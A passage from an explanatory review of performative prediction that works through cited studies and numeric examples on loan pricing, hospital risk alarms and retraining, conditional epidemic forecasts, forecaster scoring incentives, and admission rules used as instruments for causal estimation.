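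Comparing people near the threshold reveals the effect only for them. To extend it to everyone, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues again assume that the effects of features and predictions are additive, so a higher rate would raise the risk of default by the same amount for a borrower with a score of 10 as for one with a score of 50. They advise updating a model in small steps, because conclusions about a very different model depend more on such assumptions.

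### Census records with simulated incomes

To test these results, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used 195,665 records of people in California from the 2018 census survey. They kept the real features but generated each outcome by adding a linear function of the features, α times the prediction, and noise. They collected training data under a model fitted to people's real incomes, and test data under a very different model fitted to randomly shuffled incomes. They repeated each experiment with 10 random seeds.

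With a deterministic linear model, adding the prediction as a feature made the results worse. Many formulas fit the training data, and the regression returned (1 + α)Ŷ, which gives the features no direct effect. Under the new model, this formula's forecasts are wrong by the full difference between the two models' predictions, while forecasts from the features alone are wrong by only α times that difference. With α = 0.5 and a typical difference of 0.2, the extra squared error would be 0.04 with the recorded predictions and 0.01 without them.

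The researchers then changed the deployed model by adding random noise to its predictions, giving it squared and interaction terms, or rounding its predictions to four values. With any one of these changes, the regression with recorded predictions forecast about as well as a model trained directly on data from the new deployment. When data were plentiful, even a little noise was enough. In a test with neural networks, recording predictions helped once the deployed network had more than three hidden units, the number in the network that generated the direct effect.

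With only 5,000 training records, the errors grew as the new model's predictions moved further from the old one's. The researchers also fitted linear models to nonlinear outcomes, using the income data, travel times and a credit-scoring data set. Including the recorded predictions still usually helped, but when the predictions had almost no effect on outcomes, leaving them out was sometimes slightly better.

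These experiments confirm the mathematics but can't show how often real deployments meet the conditions. For example, the squared terms made the deployed model more complex than the simulated outcomes only because the researchers had chosen a straight-line relation for those outcomes. If real incomes have a curved relation to age, a straight-line regression would wrongly include the curve in its estimate of the predictions' effect.

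The paper also shows that ignoring effects between people isn't always harmful. Suppose a person's own prediction has an effect of 0.3 and the average prediction among their neighbours has an effect of 0.1. If neighbours always get the same prediction, a regression that ignores the effects between them estimates the combined effect, 0.4. This is the right number for forecasting the effect of a new model, which changes everyone's prediction at once. An experiment that changed one person's prediction at a time would measure only 0.3.

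### Lenders that randomised interest rates

A South African lender randomly assigned interest rates in 2003, though Mendler-Dünner and colleagues write that regulation currently rules this out. Karlan and Zinman's *Observing Unobservables* (2009) describes how the lender mailed loan offers at random rates to 57,533 former clients. After approving an applicant, the lender revealed the actual contract rate, which for 41% of borrowers was a surprise discount on the rate in the letter.

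Comparing borrowers who accepted the same offer but got different contract rates reveals the effect of the rate on repayment, because these borrowers differ only by chance. A high offer may also attract riskier people, so borrowers who accepted different offers can differ in risk even if they ended up with the same contract rate. The graph of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues leaves out this second effect, since it assumes that the model doesn't influence who borrows.

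Karlan and Zinman found only weak evidence that the offered rate changed who borrowed, but strong evidence that loan terms affected repayment. They roughly estimate that such responses to loan terms explain 13% to 21% of default. That range covers more than the effect of the interest rate, because their tests also used a promise of cheap future loans to clients who repaid. The lender already knew these clients and their good repayment records, so a high rate might change the mix of borrowers more among new customers.

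A nationwide experiment in Mexico gives a clearer estimate of how the interest rate affects default. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2018) analyses this experiment, which varied the terms of a credit card for new borrowers. Over 26 months, 19% of the borrowers defaulted. Cutting the interest rate by 30 percentage points lowered the default rate by 2.5 percentage points.

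This suggests that α can be small. If a bank adds one percentage point of interest for each point of predicted risk, the Mexican estimate implies an α of about 0.08. Switching between models whose predictions typically differ by 0.2 would then add only about 0.0003 to the squared error, equivalent to a typical mistake of under 2 percentage points. If the bank adds five points of interest for each point of risk, α is about 0.4. The strength of the effect therefore depends both on how borrowers respond and on the bank's pricing, which the bank controls. Refusing to lend could have a very different effect from charging a higher rate, and this experiment doesn't measure the effect of refusal.

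### Forecasting and steering

Even a bank that knows how its predictions affect borrowers must decide what to use them for. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) distinguishes forecasting outcomes accurately from steering people towards good ones. In the example with Y = 0.2x + 0.5ŷ, predicting 0.4x is accurate because the average loss is then also 0.4x. Predicting 0.2x is inaccurate, because the average loss is then 0.3x, but it leads to fewer defaults. If the bank then repeatedly retrained for accuracy on the new records, it would undo this improvement by predicting 0.3x, then 0.35x, and eventually 0.4x again.

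Kim and Perdomo's graph of outcome performativity has the same arrows as the interest-rate graph. Their function p\*(x, ŷ) gives the probability that Y = 1 for someone with features x who gets the prediction or decision ŷ.

If a lender knew p\*, it could find the best decision for each borrower under any objective, such as accuracy, profit or fewer defaults. Since p\* may be too complicated to learn, Kim and Perdomo look for a simpler substitute, which they call a performative omnipredictor. A lender that chooses decisions as if the substitute were true must do nearly as well, on every objective in a given list, as the best rule in a chosen set. They prove that such a substitute always exists, and that its size depends on the complexity of the objectives and rules but not on that of p\*. The lender can learn one from records in which it assigned decisions at random, without deploying each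 rule it is considering.

Random decisions don't help if the lender fits the wrong kind of model to the results. In an example from Kim and Perdomo, x and ŷ are each either −1 or 1, and p\*(x, ŷ) = ½ + βxŷ. For a lender, x might be whether a borrower has a salary or seasonal income, and ŷ whether the loan has monthly payments or one payment after the harvest. If β is 0.3, borrowers repay 80% of the time when the schedule matches their income and 20% of the time when it doesn't. But the average repayment rate is 50% for each schedule and for each kind of borrower. A logistic regression with separate terms for x and ŷ therefore predicts 50% for everyone, so it can't help the lender choose a schedule. Adding a term for the product xŷ solves the problem here, but in general the lender may not know which terms to add.

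Accuracy can also be a poor guide to which predictions are best. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that calibrated predictions can always be found efficiently when predictions affect only the outcome. Predictions are calibrated if, for example, the event happens in 30% of the cases given a predicted probability of 30%. Economists had shown in the 1950s that predictions can come true even when they influence the outcome, provided the outcome changes continuously with the prediction (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner). Perdomo's method doesn't need continuity because it can choose at random among several predictions.

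Calibrated predictions can be nearly useless. In Perdomo's example, there are no features, and the probability of the event is 0.01 above the prediction if the prediction is at most 0.5, and 0.01 below it otherwise. Randomly predicting either 0.5 or slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, but the average squared error is about 0.25. Always predicting 0, or always predicting 1, would reduce the error to 0.01. If the event is default, a lender that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer predicting 0, which leads to 1% of borrowers defaulting, over predicting 1, which leads to 99% defaulting.

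### A test for the arrow from prediction to outcome

A developer first needs to know whether predictions affect outcomes at all. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose testing this before deploying a model. For each case, the developer picks a prediction of 0 or 1 with equal probability, lets the decision-maker act on it and records the outcome. Randomizing removes the arrow X → Ŷ, which would otherwise confound the comparison, because a good model gives high-risk predictions to people who were already likely to default. If a chi-squared test finds a significant difference in outcomes between the two groups at the 5% level, the developer concludes that predictions affect outcomes.

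They also estimate how many cases the test needs. If the outcome occurs with probability p₀ in one group and p₁ in the other, the number per group is

N = 3.841 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²].

For a fall in default from 19% to 16.5%, as in the Mexican experiment, N is about 1,800. That is too few cases for reliable detection, although Gower-Winter and Krempl describe N as the minimum for it. The formula sets the expected result exactly at the threshold for significance, so the test would miss a real effect of that size about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about twice as many cases.

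They tried the test on six real data sets, including census incomes, loan approvals and breast cancer diagnoses, to which they added simulated effects of predictions. Using only 10% of each data set, the test detected strong effects in most runs but often missed weak ones, especially in small data sets and where one outcome was much more common than the other. An earlier method, which looks for changes in a deployed model's true positive rate, was less consistent in their comparison, even when it used all of the data. One reason is that some simulated effects occurred only when a prediction was wrong, and an accurate model makes few wrong predictions.

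Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no data set collected to study outcome performativity, so for their one real example they used data from a fashion website that had shown recommended items in random positions. They treated the position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome. They found an effect in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect was tiny, and their test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 recommendations. The example shows that the test can work on real behaviour, but an item's position on a page isn't a prediction about the customer.

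The test also assumes that predictions have a similar effect on everyone. In the example with two repayment schedules, both groups would have a repayment rate of 50%, so the test would detect no effect even though the right schedule raises a borrower's chance of repaying from 20% to 80%. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that a negative result can't rule out effects that differ between people. A lender could look for such effects by comparing outcomes within groups of similar borrowers, but each comparison would have fewer cases.

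Waiting for the outcomes may be a bigger obstacle for lenders. About 80% of the South African loans ran for four months, so the lender could soon see how its random rates had affected repayment. A mortgage lender might have to wait years while charging some randomly chosen customers more.

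## Risk alarms and epidemic forecasts: blocking the effect of deployment

A hospital installs a risk alarm to change the outcome the alarm predicts, whereas a bank doesn't want its interest rates to cause defaults. The alarm warns staff that a patient is likely to deteriorate, and they try to prevent the deterioration. When they succeed, the hospital's records show a patient with dangerous signs who came to no harm. A model retrained on many such records will rate similar patients as safe, and staff will stop getting warnings about them.

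### Three epochs of an alarm

Boeken and colleagues (2024) work through an artificial example of this. In medical terms, each patient has a severity score X, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without special care, the probability of a bad outcome (Y = 1) is σ(X − ½), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 38% for the mildest cases to 62% for the most severe. If the model's prediction Ŷ is ½ or more, the alarm sounds and staff take an action that always prevents the bad outcome.

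| Epoch | Model in use | Who gets the action | Average of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Nobody | 0.50 |
| 2 | Trained on epoch 1 | Patients with X ≥ ½ | 0.22 |
| 3 | Trained on epoch 2 | Nobody | 0.50 |

In epoch 2, only patients with X below ½ can have a bad outcome. Integrating σ(x − ½) from 0 to ½ gives ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−½)), or about 0.22.

No patient with X ≥ ½ had a bad outcome in epoch 2, so a model trained on that epoch predicts a risk of about zero for such patients. It still predicts a risk below ½ for everyone else, so the alarm never sounds in epoch 3 and the bad outcomes return.

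The paper gives the average for epoch 2 as about 1/33, or 0.03, which doesn't follow from its formula. A much steeper rise in risk would produce that figure, with about 23(X − ½) in place of X − ½. The pattern across the three epochs is the same either way.

### The graph and three quantities

The paper's graph splits the deployment node M into two nodes, D and Θ. D is 1 if the alarm is in use and 0 if not, and Θ represents the model's parameters. H is a hidden common cause of the features and the outcome.

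| Part of the graph | Arrows |
|---|---|
| The prediction | X → Ŷ ← Θ |
| Its effect on the outcome | Ŷ → Y ← D |
| Other causes of the outcome | X → Y and X ← H → Y |

When D = 0, the equation for Y does not include the prediction. With two nodes, a hospital can distinguish turning the alarm off from replacing its model.

Hidden confounding is less of a problem here than it was among loan applicants, because patients don't change their features in response to the alarm. X therefore isn't a descendant of D or Θ, so conditioning on it doesn't open a path from deployment to H.

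Boeken and colleagues define three quantities:

- The **deployment effect** is E[Y | do(D = 1, Θ = θ)] − E[Y | do(D = 0)], the change in the average outcome from using a model with parameters θ.
- The **retraining effect** is E[Y | do(D = 1, Θ = θ′)] − E[Y | do(D = 1, Θ = θ)], the change from replacing the parameters θ with θ′.
- The **performative bias** is E[Y | X, do(D = 1, Θ = θ)] − E[Y | X, do(D = 0)], the change in the risk recorded for patients with given features.

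By the printed formula, the effect of deploying the alarm in epoch 2 is −0.28, and that of the naive retraining is +0.28. For a patient with X = 0.8, the performative bias in epoch 2 is −0.57, because the risk has fallen from 57% to zero.

No prediction for this patient can be accurate, because any prediction below ½ leaves the risk at 57% and any prediction of ½ or more reduces it to zero. The paper therefore proposes that an alarm predict the baseline risk, E[Y | X, do(D = 0)], which is the risk if the alarm were not in use.

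It proves that this is the best prediction if staff act whenever it exceeds the risk that would remain after acting. No other prediction leads to fewer bad outcomes, and any that leads to equally few requires at least as many actions. This definition of best puts any reduction in risk, however small, ahead of the burden of acting. In the three-epoch example, where the action removes all risk, staff would have to act on everybody. A hospital with limited staff would need a higher threshold.

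### Why the hospital's records are not enough

Suppose a hospital has records of X and Y only from epoch 2, in which no patient with X = 0.8 had a bad outcome. The alarm may have saved 57% of them, or they may never have been at risk. Both histories produce the same records, so more records of this kind won't show which is true. The records of a hospital that has not yet deployed its alarm don't show how staff will respond to it. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions or data, none of the three quantities can be calculated from features and outcomes recorded under only one value of D and Θ.

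A hospital with outcomes from both epochs could compare them. In the example, it could also keep using its first model. But patients and treatments change over the years, and a hospital whose alarm has been running for a decade may have no recent outcomes for patients treated without it.

The solution is to record more variables. A domain pivot is a set of variables, X and Z together, that makes the outcome independent of deployment:

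Y ⊥ (D, Θ) | X, Z.

This is the deployment-node test with Z added to the features, and it corresponds to a stable set of features in a selection diagram. The simplest candidate for Z is each patient's treatment, A. If the alarm affects patients only by changing their treatment, the graph contains Ŷ → A → Y and D → A, with no other path from deployment to the outcome. If doctors also consider a variable C outside X, such as how frail a patient looks, and C affects the outcome too, then Z must also include C, because conditioning on A alone opens the path D → A ← C → Y.

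Given a pivot Z, the hospital needs data on X, Z and the outcome Y from the current setting, but only on X and Z from the setting it wants to know about. The paper proves that these data are enough if Z is a pivot and every combination of X and Z that occurs in the other setting also occurs in the current one. If Z isn't a pivot, the data are not enough in general.

A hospital can ask doctors which treatments they would choose in a setting that doesn't exist. Before deployment, it can show one doctor the prediction and record what they would prescribe, while another doctor who hasn't seen it treats the patient. Once the alarm is in use, the hospital can ask doctors for their plan before showing them the prediction.

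### Repeated regression

The estimation method, repeated regression, fits one model to predict outcomes and then a second model to the first one's predictions. In an invented example, a hospital that uses an alarm has 100 patients with the same high-risk features. Staff treat 80 of them, and 8 of those die. Another 8 die among the 20 untreated patients, so the recorded risk is 16%. Doctors who haven't seen the alarm say they would treat only 30 of the 100.

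1. The hospital uses its records to estimate the risk from features and treatment together. The result is 10% with treatment and 40% without.
2. It applies these estimates to the treatments that doctors would have chosen without the alarm. This gives 30 patients a risk of 10% and 70 patients a risk of 40%.
3. It fits a second regression that predicts these estimated risks from the features alone. For these patients, the answer is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 40% = 31%.

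The performative bias is thus −15 percentage points. If the alarm sounds at a risk of 25%, a naively retrained model would no longer trigger it for these patients, but the corrected model would. The final model uses only X, so the hospital can predict a new patient's risk without knowing their treatment. To estimate the effect of deployment or retraining, the hospital can skip the last step and average the estimated risks over all patients.

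In the three-epoch example, Boeken and colleagues use X and the action as the pivot. Before epoch 2, they estimate a deployment effect of −0.47, so they deploy the alarm. Before epoch 3, they estimate a retraining effect of +0.47 and reject the new model. By the printed formula, these effects should again be −0.28 and +0.28. Repeated regression also recovers the baseline risk curve from epoch 2, so the corrected alarm would keep sounding.

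These results depend on the shape of the regression as well as the pivot, because the example violates the paper's condition on X and Z. Nobody gets the action in epoch 1, so records from that epoch can't show its effect. In epoch 2, every patient with X ≥ ½ gets it, so there are no severe cases without it. The estimated baseline risk of severe cases is extrapolated from milder ones, which works because the regression has the same general shape as the true curve.

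The same method can correct for missing outcomes. A hospital may send low-risk patients home and never learn what happened to them. It can then add a node S to the graph for whether a patient's outcome was recorded, and look for a Z that separates the outcome from S as well as from D and Θ.

### When a pivot is believable

A recorded treatment is a plausible pivot if the alarm prompts one specific action. Sepsis alarms, which warn of a dangerous reaction to infection, prompt staff to give antibiotics, and hospitals record when they do. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reviews a trial in Thailand in which a sepsis alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The trial is direct evidence for the arrow from deployment to treatment.

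But a nurse who hears an alarm may also check on the patient more often or call a senior doctor, and the records may not show either. If these responses help, deployment affects the outcome through a path that bypasses the recorded treatment. The graph also leaves out effects on other patients, such as those who get less attention while staff respond to alarms. A hospital can't test the independence before deployment because it has no outcomes yet from when the alarm is in use.

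Leaving out a reason for treatment can cause a large error. Suppose half of the 100 patients look frail, and treatment cuts the risk of death from 60% to 15% for them and from 20% to 5% for the others. With the alarm, staff treat 48 frail patients and 32 others. Without it, they would treat 25 frail patients and 5 others, and 28 of the 100 would die. If the hospital doesn't record frailty, repeated regression gives a baseline risk of 20% instead of 28%, because most of the untreated patients in its records were not frail. An alarm set at 25% would then stop sounding, despite the correction.

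Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a related correction for judging an alarm already in use. Suppose the alarm sounds for 100 patients, and 12 of them deteriorate. Since deployment, 90 of the 100 get the treatment instead of 50, and the treatment lowers the risk of deterioration by 20 percentage points. The 40 extra treatments prevented about 8 cases, so the alarm correctly flagged about 20 patients, not 12.

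In their simulations, when the probability of treatment rose by 0.16, the uncorrected sensitivity (the share of cases that the alarm detects) was off by about 40% and the uncorrected precision (the share of alarms that are right) by about 65%. The corrected figures closely followed the true ones. The method assumes that the alarm affects patients only through the treatment, and it requires an unbiased estimate of the treatment's effect. Ansari and colleagues warn that adding the treatment to the model as a feature can make matters worse. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so the model may associate treatment with higher risk.

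### How much alarms degrade in practice

The largest estimates of the damage from retraining come from simulations. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used records of 130,000 intensive care patients to simulate what happens when hospitals act on a model and then retrain it. In one scenario, staff prevented 5% of the deaths that a model correctly predicted. After one retraining, the model's AUC, the probability that it gives a higher risk to a random patient who dies than to a random survivor, fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Its specificity, the share of survivors for whom it gave no warning, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% in the published version of the study.

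Retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in the three-epoch example. Prevented deaths caused only part of the decline in performance, because the simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients correctly rated as safe would die of neglect. Vaid and colleagues tried two remedies: adding a feature for whether staff had acted on a prediction, and dropping the patients whose predictions staff had acted on. Neither fully restored the models' performance. Dropping patients conditions on an effect of the prediction and removes many of the severe cases a model could learn from.

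An alarm can also distort the data used to train a different model. In another scenario, the hospital first used a model to prevent kidney injury and then trained a new model to predict deaths. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. Preventing half of the correctly predicted injuries changed 185 of these deaths to survivals, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

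Real alarms may have smaller effects than these simulations suggest. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), an alarm sounded for 2,906 hospital patients, and staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of them within 24 hours. About 15 of those 1,409 (1.06%) had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with about 31 of the rest (2.07%). Staff chose whom to reassess or treat, so the groups may have differed in other ways, though the gap remained after statistical adjustment. If the staff's response caused the whole difference, it lowered the alarm's measured precision only from about 2.1% to 1.6%.

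An alarm can also score poorly after deployment because it detects cases poorly. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) describes an external test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used. The model had an AUC of 0.63 and missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Prevention lowers measured sensitivity, but for an alarm that really detects 60% of cases to appear to miss two thirds, staff would have to prevent two thirds of the cases it flags. That seems too many, so weak detection is probably the main explanation.

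Even a hospital's first model may be trained on data that an alarm has already changed. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) use data from King's College Hospital in London to show that evaluations of new models can be paradoxical if they ignore existing early warning systems. In a hospital that already has such a system, D = 0 means care with the old warnings, and the baseline risk is the risk that remains after staff respond to them.

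Retraining is still useful when the model doesn't cause the shift. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) simulated six years of predicting which emergency patients a hospital would admit. Retraining every six months raised the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. The predictions in this simulation couldn't change who was admitted, so the new records reflected only changes in patients and hospital practice.

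### Accurate models that harm patients

Staff may give up on treatment when the predicted risk is high, which makes the prediction come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and more of them die. After retraining, the model predicts 0%. Repeated regression can't correct this if no such patient gets ECMO any more, because the records then contain no outcomes for these patients on ECMO.

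Such a model can look better after deployment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that used to give radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and now reserves it for patients likely to live at least six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours benefit most from radiotherapy, but they lose it because their prognosis is worse.

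Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive for six months both before and after the change. Among the others, survival falls from 50% to 30% without radiotherapy. Average survival drops from 60% to 50%, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out how to interpret the change in AUC for a model with one yes-or-no feature, used in a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. For example, if the hospital used to treat no one and now treats high-risk patients, a fall in the AUC is a good sign because it means the high-risk group is doing better.

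They also prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, the model would still predict 50% survival for the second group when only 30% survive, so a calibration check would reveal the harm. With more features, though, benefits and harms could cancel out among patients with the same predicted risk, so the model could stay calibrated while changing many individual outcomes.

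Both papers recommend trials that randomly assign the model to some hospitals, teams or caregivers. Comparing patient outcomes between the groups estimates the deployment effect without a pivot. Such trials are expensive and slow, and hospitals seldom study alarms after installing them. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (2026), a review of 20 studies, found only two such evaluations.

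### Forecasts that depend on policy

A published forecast of Covid-19 cases can, like an alarm, prompt action that makes it wrong. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a simplified example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Let F be the published probability of many cases. If F is above ½, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise it does nothing and there are many. No value of F is correct, because the true probability is 0 whenever F is above ½ and 1 whenever it isn't.

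The forecaster can instead publish one forecast for each policy, giving a 100% chance of many cases without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Both are correct, whatever the government decides. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution. With separate forecasts, though, a reader who wants to know how many cases to expect also has to guess the policy.

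Let A now stand for the policy. The relation between A and Y is forecast-invariant if P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A), meaning that the forecast F doesn't change the outcome Y expected under each policy. This holds if A d-separates F from Y, as in the graph F → A → Y with no common cause of A and Y.

The main theorem shows that, for a given causal graph, these statements are equivalent:

- A d-separates F from Y.
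- Y given A is forecast-invariant in every model that fits the graph.
- Every model that fits the graph has a correct conditional forecast.
- Every model that fits the graph has a conditional forecast that is correct for all policies that could occur once it is published.

If conditioning on the policy leaves a path open from the forecast to the outcome, every forecast is wrong in at least one model with that graph. The proof constructs such a model by making the outcome always contradict the published forecast. Other models with the same graph may still have correct forecasts, so the theorem shows only that the graph alone cannot guarantee one.

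For Covid-19, the graph probably had the path F → behaviour → Y, because people who read an alarming forecast may stay at home before any policy changes. The forecaster would then have to condition on behaviour too. Officials may also react to hospital occupancy, which helps to predict future cases. This makes policy (A) a collider, so the forecast has to be conditional on occupancy as well as policy. Boeken and colleagues mention that forecasters in Germany and Poland avoided much of the problem by predicting only a short time ahead, before new policies could have much effect.

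### Paying forecasters for accuracy

Even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may have no reason to publish it. Forecasters are often judged by the Brier score, −(f − y)², where f is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. When forecasts don't affect outcomes, a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the true probability.

Suppose that a decision-maker wants Y = 1 and picks the action with the higher forecast. The true probability of Y = 1 is 50% for action 0 and 25% for action 1. If the forecaster reports both numbers honestly, the decision-maker picks action 0 and the forecaster's expected score is −0.25. If the forecaster reports 20% for action 0 instead, the decision-maker picks action 1 and the expected score rises to −0.19. The false forecast is never tested because action 0 isn't taken, so the forecaster gains by steering the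 decision-maker to the more predictable action, even though it is worse.

This happens even though the forecast does not change the distribution of the outcome given the action. Boeken and colleagues prove a more general version, in which decision-makers can respond to forecasts in any way. For a broad class of ordinary scoring rules, some response lets a forecaster score better by lying, even about the action that the decision-maker ends up taking.

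One remedy is to reward the forecaster according to the decision-maker's results. In the example, an honest forecaster then earns 0.5 on average and one who tells the lie earns 0.25. But a forecaster who overstates the chance for action 0 as 90% also earns 0.5, so the paper adds a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make the worse action attractive. With a bonus of 0.2 × (1 − squared error), the forecaster earns 0.65 for honesty, 0.62 for the overstatement and 0.41 for the original lie. This works if the decision-maker always picks the action with the best forecast and the values of any two actions differ by at least a known amount.

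Another remedy corrects for how hard the outcome is to predict. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected squared error is (p − f)² + p(1 − p), and the second term remains even when the forecast is perfect. Scoring only the first term removes the reward for steering people towards predictable actions. In the example, however, the false forecast for action 0 is still not penalized, because nobody takes that action. The method also needs at least two outcomes for each action under the same forecast. An alarm used on thousands of patients can provide these, but a national epidemic forecast usually has only one outcome.

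Conditional forecasts also solve the retraining problem. Boeken and colleagues prove that, given enough data, a model retrained to predict Y from A is correct after one round, and further retraining doesn't change it. The proof assumes that the relation between action and outcome is forecast-invariant and that every action always has some chance of being taken. A hospital using conditional forecasts would show staff two risks for each patient, such as 40% without treatment and 10% with it. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models of this kind, which they call prediction under intervention, but note that the models need high-quality data, ideally from randomised trials. The data must also include some untreated patients of every kind. If staff start treating every patient the alarm flags, the hospital gets no new evidence about the risk of leaving such patients untreated.

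## Admission rules as experiments on the graph

A college wants to know whether better high-school grades help students do well in college. It records each applicant's grades and test score, and later their college grade point average (GPA). It doesn't record ability or family background, which can affect all of these. The college can't separate the effect of grades from the effect of background by collecting more records of the same kind. But it can change how much its admission rule rewards grades, and applicants will respond.

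*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) uses applicants' responses to the announced admission rule to estimate causal effects. It treats the rule as an instrument, a variable that changes the features, affects the outcome only through them and is independent of the hidden causes.

### Comparing two rules

In their graph, the rule is the deployment node M:

M → A → X′ → Y′ and X′ ← U → Y′

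A is the effort applicants put in, X′ is their features when they apply, Y′ is their college GPA and U is their background. A regression of Y′ on X′ mixes the effect of the features with the association due to U. But the admission rule M is independent of U, because X′ is a collider on the path between them. If average GPA differs between two rules, the change in features must have caused the difference. The analyst has to compare averages without conditioning on X′, because conditioning would open the path between M and U.

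In an invented example, a college scores applicants on one feature, their high-school grades. Half of the applicants come from well-off families. Each extra point of high-school grades raises college GPA by 0.5, and a well-off background directly adds 0.8. The college announces a weight on grades of 1 for some randomly chosen applicants and 2 for the others, and everyone works to raise their score.

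| | Grades, weight 1 | GPA, weight 1 | Grades, weight 2 | GPA, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less well-off | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Well-off | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Average | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

Under either rule alone, well-off students have grades 0.8 higher and a GPA 1.2 higher. A regression would therefore estimate an effect of 1.5, three times the true one. The instrument gives the right answer in three steps:

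1. Estimate how much the rule changes grades. Raising the weight by 1 raises them by 0.4.
2. Estimate how much the rule changes GPA. The same increase raises it by 0.2.
3. Divide the second number by the first, which gives 0.5.

This is two-stage least squares. With several features, the first step gives a matrix Ω, the second gives a vector λ, and the estimated effects are Ω⁻¹λ. The rules must vary enough to move each feature separately, so two features need at least three different rules. If test scores have no effect on GPA, a rule that rewards higher scores raises them without changing GPA, so the estimated effect is zero.

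Miller and colleagues proved that rules that induce improvement are hard to design when the designer has only passive records. Their theorem doesn't apply here because the college intervenes on the graph.

The college could make small random changes to its usual rule, or use past changes that had nothing to do with who was applying. Small changes make this slow, though, because smaller effects take more applicants to measure. In the example, the heavier weight raises grades by 0.4, and estimating that effect with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 200 applicants under each rule. If the effect were only 0.04, the same precision relative to the effect would take about 20,000.

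### When the rule is a bad instrument

The method fails if the rule also affects the outcome other than through grades. Suppose the college also gives scholarships to applicants with high scores. The heavier weight then leads to more scholarships, which raise average GPA by 0.1. Average GPA rises by 0.3 in total, and the estimated effect of grades is 0.75 instead of 0.5.

It also fails if the college chooses its rule in response to the applicants, which adds an arrow from U to M. Suppose the college uses the heavier weight in a year when 75% of applicants are well-off. Average grades are then 3.4, which is 0.6 higher than under the first rule, and average GPA is 2.9, which is 0.5 higher. This gives an estimate of 0.83.

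The rule may also change something unrecorded that affects the outcome, such as study habits. Harris and colleagues assume that an applicant's hidden characteristics are fixed, and show why this assumption is necessary. If a hidden feature always equals the recorded one, no amount of data can distinguish a model in which each has an effect of 1 from a model in which the recorded feature has an effect of 2 and the hidden one has none, because both models give the same outcomes.

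### Retraining can also reveal causes

Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020) ask in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* whether a college could find the causal features just by retraining its model on new applicants. In their example, success at college is correlated with both high-school grades and the make of car parents drive to visit day. If the college rewards expensive cars, families will rent them. The correlation between cars and success then weakens, and the college gives cars less weight the next year.

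In the simplest version, two features have the same value as each other for every applicant in the old data, but only the first affects the outcome. Weights of 1 and 0 fit these data perfectly, and so do weights of 0.3 and 0.7. If the college uses 0.3 and 0.7 and applicants raise only the second feature by one unit, their predicted outcome rises by 0.7 but their true outcome doesn't change. The rule doesn't fit these new records, so retraining on them corrects it.

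But retraining can get stuck, because it reveals the effects only of features that people have changed. In another of the paper's examples, two features have true effects of 1 and 2. Everyone starts with zero on both and can raise one of them by one unit. The initial rule happens to favour the first feature, so everyone raises it. Any weight on the second feature then fits the records, and a common way to break the tie is to choose the smallest weights that fit. This gives the second feature a weight of zero, so nobody ever raises it, although doing so would help twice as much.

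Bechavod and colleagues fix this by adding a large weight on directions that applicants haven't yet explored. They prove that people will try every feature within as many rounds as there are features, and that the estimated effects approach the true ones as the number of applicants grows. They prefer this to testing one feature at a time, since a bank may not want to ignore most of what it knows about a customer. But their rule can require a very large weight on an untested feature, which a college might find just as hard to defend.

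Their model also has no hidden common causes. In the example with two rules, a regression on all the records from both gives 1.3, which is closer to 0.5 than the original 1.5 but still far too high, so retraining on such data needs the instrument as well. The changes must also be real, because forged grades make grades look less useful than they are.

### Three aims for one rule

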